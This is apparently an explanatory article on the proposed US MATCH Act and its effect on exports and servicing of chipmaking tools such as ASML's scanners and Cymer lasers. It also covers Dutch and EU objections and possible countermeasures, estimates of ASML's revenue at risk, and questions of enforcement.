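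Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, then said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). That report appeared on the morning of 8 December, and the defence bill's text, released later that day, included a version of the act.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official who supports the act, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the new version was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can buy today. "Several" suggests a shorter list than in April. He didn't mention servicing, so it's unclear from his description whether that ban survived.

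The MATCH Act's effect depends largely on what counts as American technology. If the term covers only American-made parts, ASML could in principle sell China a scanner with a Japanese laser and no American components. If it also covers chips inside the scanner that were made with American tools, almost every scanner would contain American technology.

As of 9 December the House had not voted on the defence bill, which would still need approval from the Senate and the president. The White House has distanced itself from the act. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reports that, according to a senior European official, the White House had described the act as an initiative of Congress.

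### One scanner, one worn-out part

Suppose an NXT:1980Di in a Chinese fab needs a new discharge chamber for its laser, and Cymer makes the chamber in San Diego. The effect of the original House bill would depend on who owned the fab and what it made.

The bill would change little for the chamber at an SMIC fab that makes advanced chips, because the chamber already needs an American licence and BIS generally presumes denial. But the fab can now look for a Japanese laser from Gigaphoton, and an ASML engineer can fit and calibrate it, as long as the Japanese and Dutch governments don't object. The bill would close off that option. The Japanese laser would almost certainly contain a chip that brought it under the ban. The bill's definition of servicing also includes remote advice on maintenance, so the engineer couldn't help by phone either. If the Japanese and Dutch governments didn't refuse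 permission, the United States would.

Today, Cymer can usually send the American-made chamber without a licence to a Chinese-owned fab that makes only older chips and isn't on any American list. Under the bill, Cymer would need a licence and would be refused one unless officials decided that China already made a comparable part in volume. This would happen even if the Netherlands and Japan met every demand, because the bill requires separate rules for American-made tools and components.

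| Item or service | Today | Under the House bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| American laser part, SMIC's advanced fab | American licence, presumption of denial | American licence, policy of denial |
| Japanese laser, same fab | Japan decides | Banned by Japan or the United States |
| Visit from an ASML engineer, same fab | Generally possible, though some know-how needs a Dutch licence | Banned by the Netherlands or the United States |
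| American laser part, Chinese-owned fab for older chips | Usually no licence | Banned if China makes nothing comparable |
| American laser part, Samsung's plant in Xi'an | Covered by yearly American approval | Exempt from the country-wide ban |

ChinaTalk considers it unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers once ASML could no longer work on the machines. The bill's text suggests they could not, because it covers components as well as machines, and the committee version names deep-ultraviolet light sources among the parts that officials must assess.

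The committee version would leave more room for exceptions. Officials could approve a part despite the presumption of denial, and perhaps also a safety inspection or repair. The defence bill's effect is harder to predict, because a ban on exporting new tools would not necessarily affect parts and servicing for old ones.

### The case for matching rules

The sponsors mainly argue that American companies follow stricter rules than their foreign competitors. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA can't service tools at advanced Chinese fabs, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can. Washington tightened its rules first because it expected its allies to follow, and ChinaTalk notes that they have only partly done so. In a statement published by Senate Democrats, Saif Khan, a former White House technology official, argued that closing the remaining gaps would give the United States a lasting lead in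 AI and other technologies.

A ban on new immersion scanners would limit China's future growth in chip production much more than its current production, because China already has several hundred of these scanners and needs only a few dozen for its present output of advanced logic chips. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, overlooked the existing scanners when he said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips."

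A ban on servicing could have a faster effect. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the tools would stop working within a year. But most of the engineers who maintain them are Chinese, hired locally by ASML and Tokyo Electron or by subcontractors. The fabs could hire them, probably for more money. Parts would be harder to replace, although unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of some. A gradual loss of precision and output seems more likely than a sudden stop, and that loss would matter most for the multi-patterned chips the act targets.

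### The objections and the replies

The Dutch government objects mainly to American law interfering with its own decisions. It believes each country should set its own export rules. "Extraterritorial measures run counter to this principle and are unacceptable between partners," a foreign ministry spokesperson said in November (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Maroš Šefčovič, the European trade commissioner, said in early December that allies should agree on export controls through consultation rather than have them imposed.

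Supporters reply that consultation since the Biden administration has produced too little. An ally could also avoid the American rule by adopting its own. ChinaTalk adds that the Netherlands and Japan already tolerate American authority over their companies' tools when those tools ship from other countries. But that authority exempts exports from the Netherlands and Japan themselves, so tolerating it is very different from accepting a rule written to override their decisions. The bill also offers allies a narrow choice, since the same sales would end under either country's rule.

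CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* argues that the Netherlands and Japan cannot legally control goods that the Wassenaar Arrangement doesn't cover, and that new controls would need a lot of work by their parliaments. The first claim is wrong, since both countries did this in 2023, and a Dutch minister can extend the control list without a vote in parliament. But the bill would require more than a longer list. The Dutch government judges each sale separately, has no public list of banned Chinese companies, and does not forbid an engineer's visit as such. Matching the bill in full could well need new legislation, which would be difficult to pass in 150 days.

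CSIS also warns about memory chips, whose prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. Data centres will take an estimated 70% of the year's supply. The Chinese producers CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML's machines, so cutting them off from parts and servicing could worsen the shortage, including for American AI companies. The bill's exemption for Samsung's and SK Hynix's existing plants removes a large part of this risk, but it doesn't cover CXMT and YMTC, whose growth the sponsors want to stop. The loss of supply would depend on how quickly those two companies' machines deteriorated.

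ASML objects that a ban would push China to develop competing tools faster. Even if it did, Chinese fabs could be short of machines for years.

Beijing's likely response also worries European governments. In April 2026, China issued supply-chain security regulations that combine its export controls and anti-sanctions rules in one framework. CSIS expects the act to speed up China's use of these regulations, and the Netherlands would be an obvious target, as it was in the dispute over Nexperia. China could punish ASML for obeying a Dutch ban as easily as for obeying an American one.

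ChinaTalk suggests that retaliation against the United States might be milder because Congress would be responsible. President Trump could tell Xi Jinping that he did not control the decision, as earlier administrations could when Congress restricted trade with the Soviet Union in 1974 and guaranteed arms sales to Taiwan in 1979. This seems optimistic, because Trump would have to sign the defence bill and China would lose access to the same machines whoever made the decision.

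### How much ASML could lose

ASML had sales of €32.7 billion (about $38.2 billion) in 2025, and customers in China accounted for about 30% of that, according to Manufacturing Dive. CSIS puts the share at 27%. Machines made up about €8.1 billion of the sales to China, so servicing, parts and upgrades probably brought in between €0.7 billion and €1.7 billion. A servicing ban would therefore cost ASML much less than a sales ban, although it could do more immediate harm to Chinese fabs.

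The highest estimate of the revenue at risk, from an October article by IO+, is up to $9 billion (about €7.7 billion), nearly everything ASML expects to sell in China in 2026. It is best treated as an upper limit because the original bills exempt existing foreign-owned fabs and don't automatically ban dry scanners for ordinary customers.

Chinese customers spent roughly €6.5 billion on immersion scanners, if they bought the same mix of non-EUV products as ASML's other customers. Immersion scanners made up 42% of ASML's machine sales in 2025, and all non-EUV products, including immersion, made up 52%. At that ratio, immersion scanners would account for about four fifths of the €8.1 billion Chinese customers spent.

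JPMorgan's estimate is lower. 葉 reports that the bank thinks the proposed controls could reduce ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. That would be €4 billion on sales of €40 billion, which ASML might reach in 2026.

| Estimate | Yearly revenue at risk | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| IO+ | up to €7.7 billion | Almost all sales in China |
| Calculation from 2025 sales | about €6.5 billion | Immersion machines only |
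| JPMorgan | about €4 billion at 2026 sales | Expected loss in 2028 |

A fair estimate of ASML's lost revenue under the original bill is €4 billion to €6.5 billion a year. The loss could be smaller if chipmakers elsewhere bought some of the machines. The defence bill's version would probably cost ASML less if its list of tools is shorter, but the list includes immersion scanners, the item that matters most to the company.

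Tokyo Electron may have more to lose relative to its size, because China provides more than 40% of its revenue. Nikon's immersion scanners would come under the same ban as ASML's.

### What Europe could do

The Dutch government has tried persuasion first. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament in May that the Netherlands had raised its objections with Congress and the administration, the South China Morning Post reported. In June he met Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and members of Congress, according to Sterling and Alper's *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*. He planned to return to Washington on 9 and 10 December. He and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, have promised to do everything they can to stop the act. Dutch MPs support them, and some want European-level protection, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

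The EU's anti-coercion law, in force since December 2023, is the most obvious European instrument. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state change its policy, which describes the act's deadline fairly well. The law works in stages:

1. The European Commission investigates, normally for up to four months.
2. A qualified majority of member states must agree that coercion is taking place.
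3. The EU tries to settle the matter by negotiation.
4. If that fails, the Commission can impose tariffs or restrict exports, services, investment and access to public contracts.

The Netherlands can't start countermeasures alone, and the process could easily outlast a 150-day deadline. Other member states would also have to risk American retaliation to protect ASML's sales to China. The law is therefore more useful as a threat during negotiations than as a way to stop the MATCH Act.

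The EU could also add the American rules to its blocking statute. ASML would then break European law if it stopped serving its Chinese customers and American law if it continued. When the EU used the statute against American sanctions on Iran in 2018, many large European companies left Iran anyway, because they had more to lose in the United States.

A partial agreement looks more realistic. The bills accept allied policies that have "the same practical effect" as American ones, so the Dutch government could keep its own system and apply it more strictly. It could add the NXT:1965i to its control list, refuse more licences for advanced fabs and require a licence to service them. The Netherlands would keep formal control of its exports but give up much of the policy it has been defending.

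### Could Washington enforce it?

The United States can't make a Dutch minister refuse ASML an export licence, but it can punish ASML for using one. ChinaTalk lists fines, seizure of assets and exclusion from American technology as possible penalties. Complete exclusion isn't a credible threat because it would also deprive American fabs of EUV machines. Washington could more plausibly fine ASML or restrict its supply of Cymer lasers. The committee version would also have the Commerce Department write to toolmakers' chief executives to explain the penalties they would face.

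ASML would probably comply under protest. It sells more than €4 billion a year to American customers, about as much as JPMorgan thinks the controls would cost it.

The Soviet pipeline dispute of 1982 is the main example of allies defeating such a rule. They succeeded partly because European governments, which saw the pipeline as important to their energy supply, ordered their companies to continue the work. To do the same, the Dutch government would have to order ASML to keep repairing SMIC's scanners, which is hard to imagine when its own policy is to restrict advanced Chinese fabs.

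Enforcement would be harder inside China. Former ASML engineers working for a Chinese company have little reason to obey American law, and BIS can't easily trace a second-hand part. CSIS reports that BIS has lost many of its experienced negotiators and cut back its contacts with foreign governments, so it may struggle to agree on matching rules with two countries in a few months. The administration's willingness to enforce the law may matter most. ChinaTalk expects officials to enforce only the minimum required, and the law would let them decide whether an ally's rules had the same practical effect.
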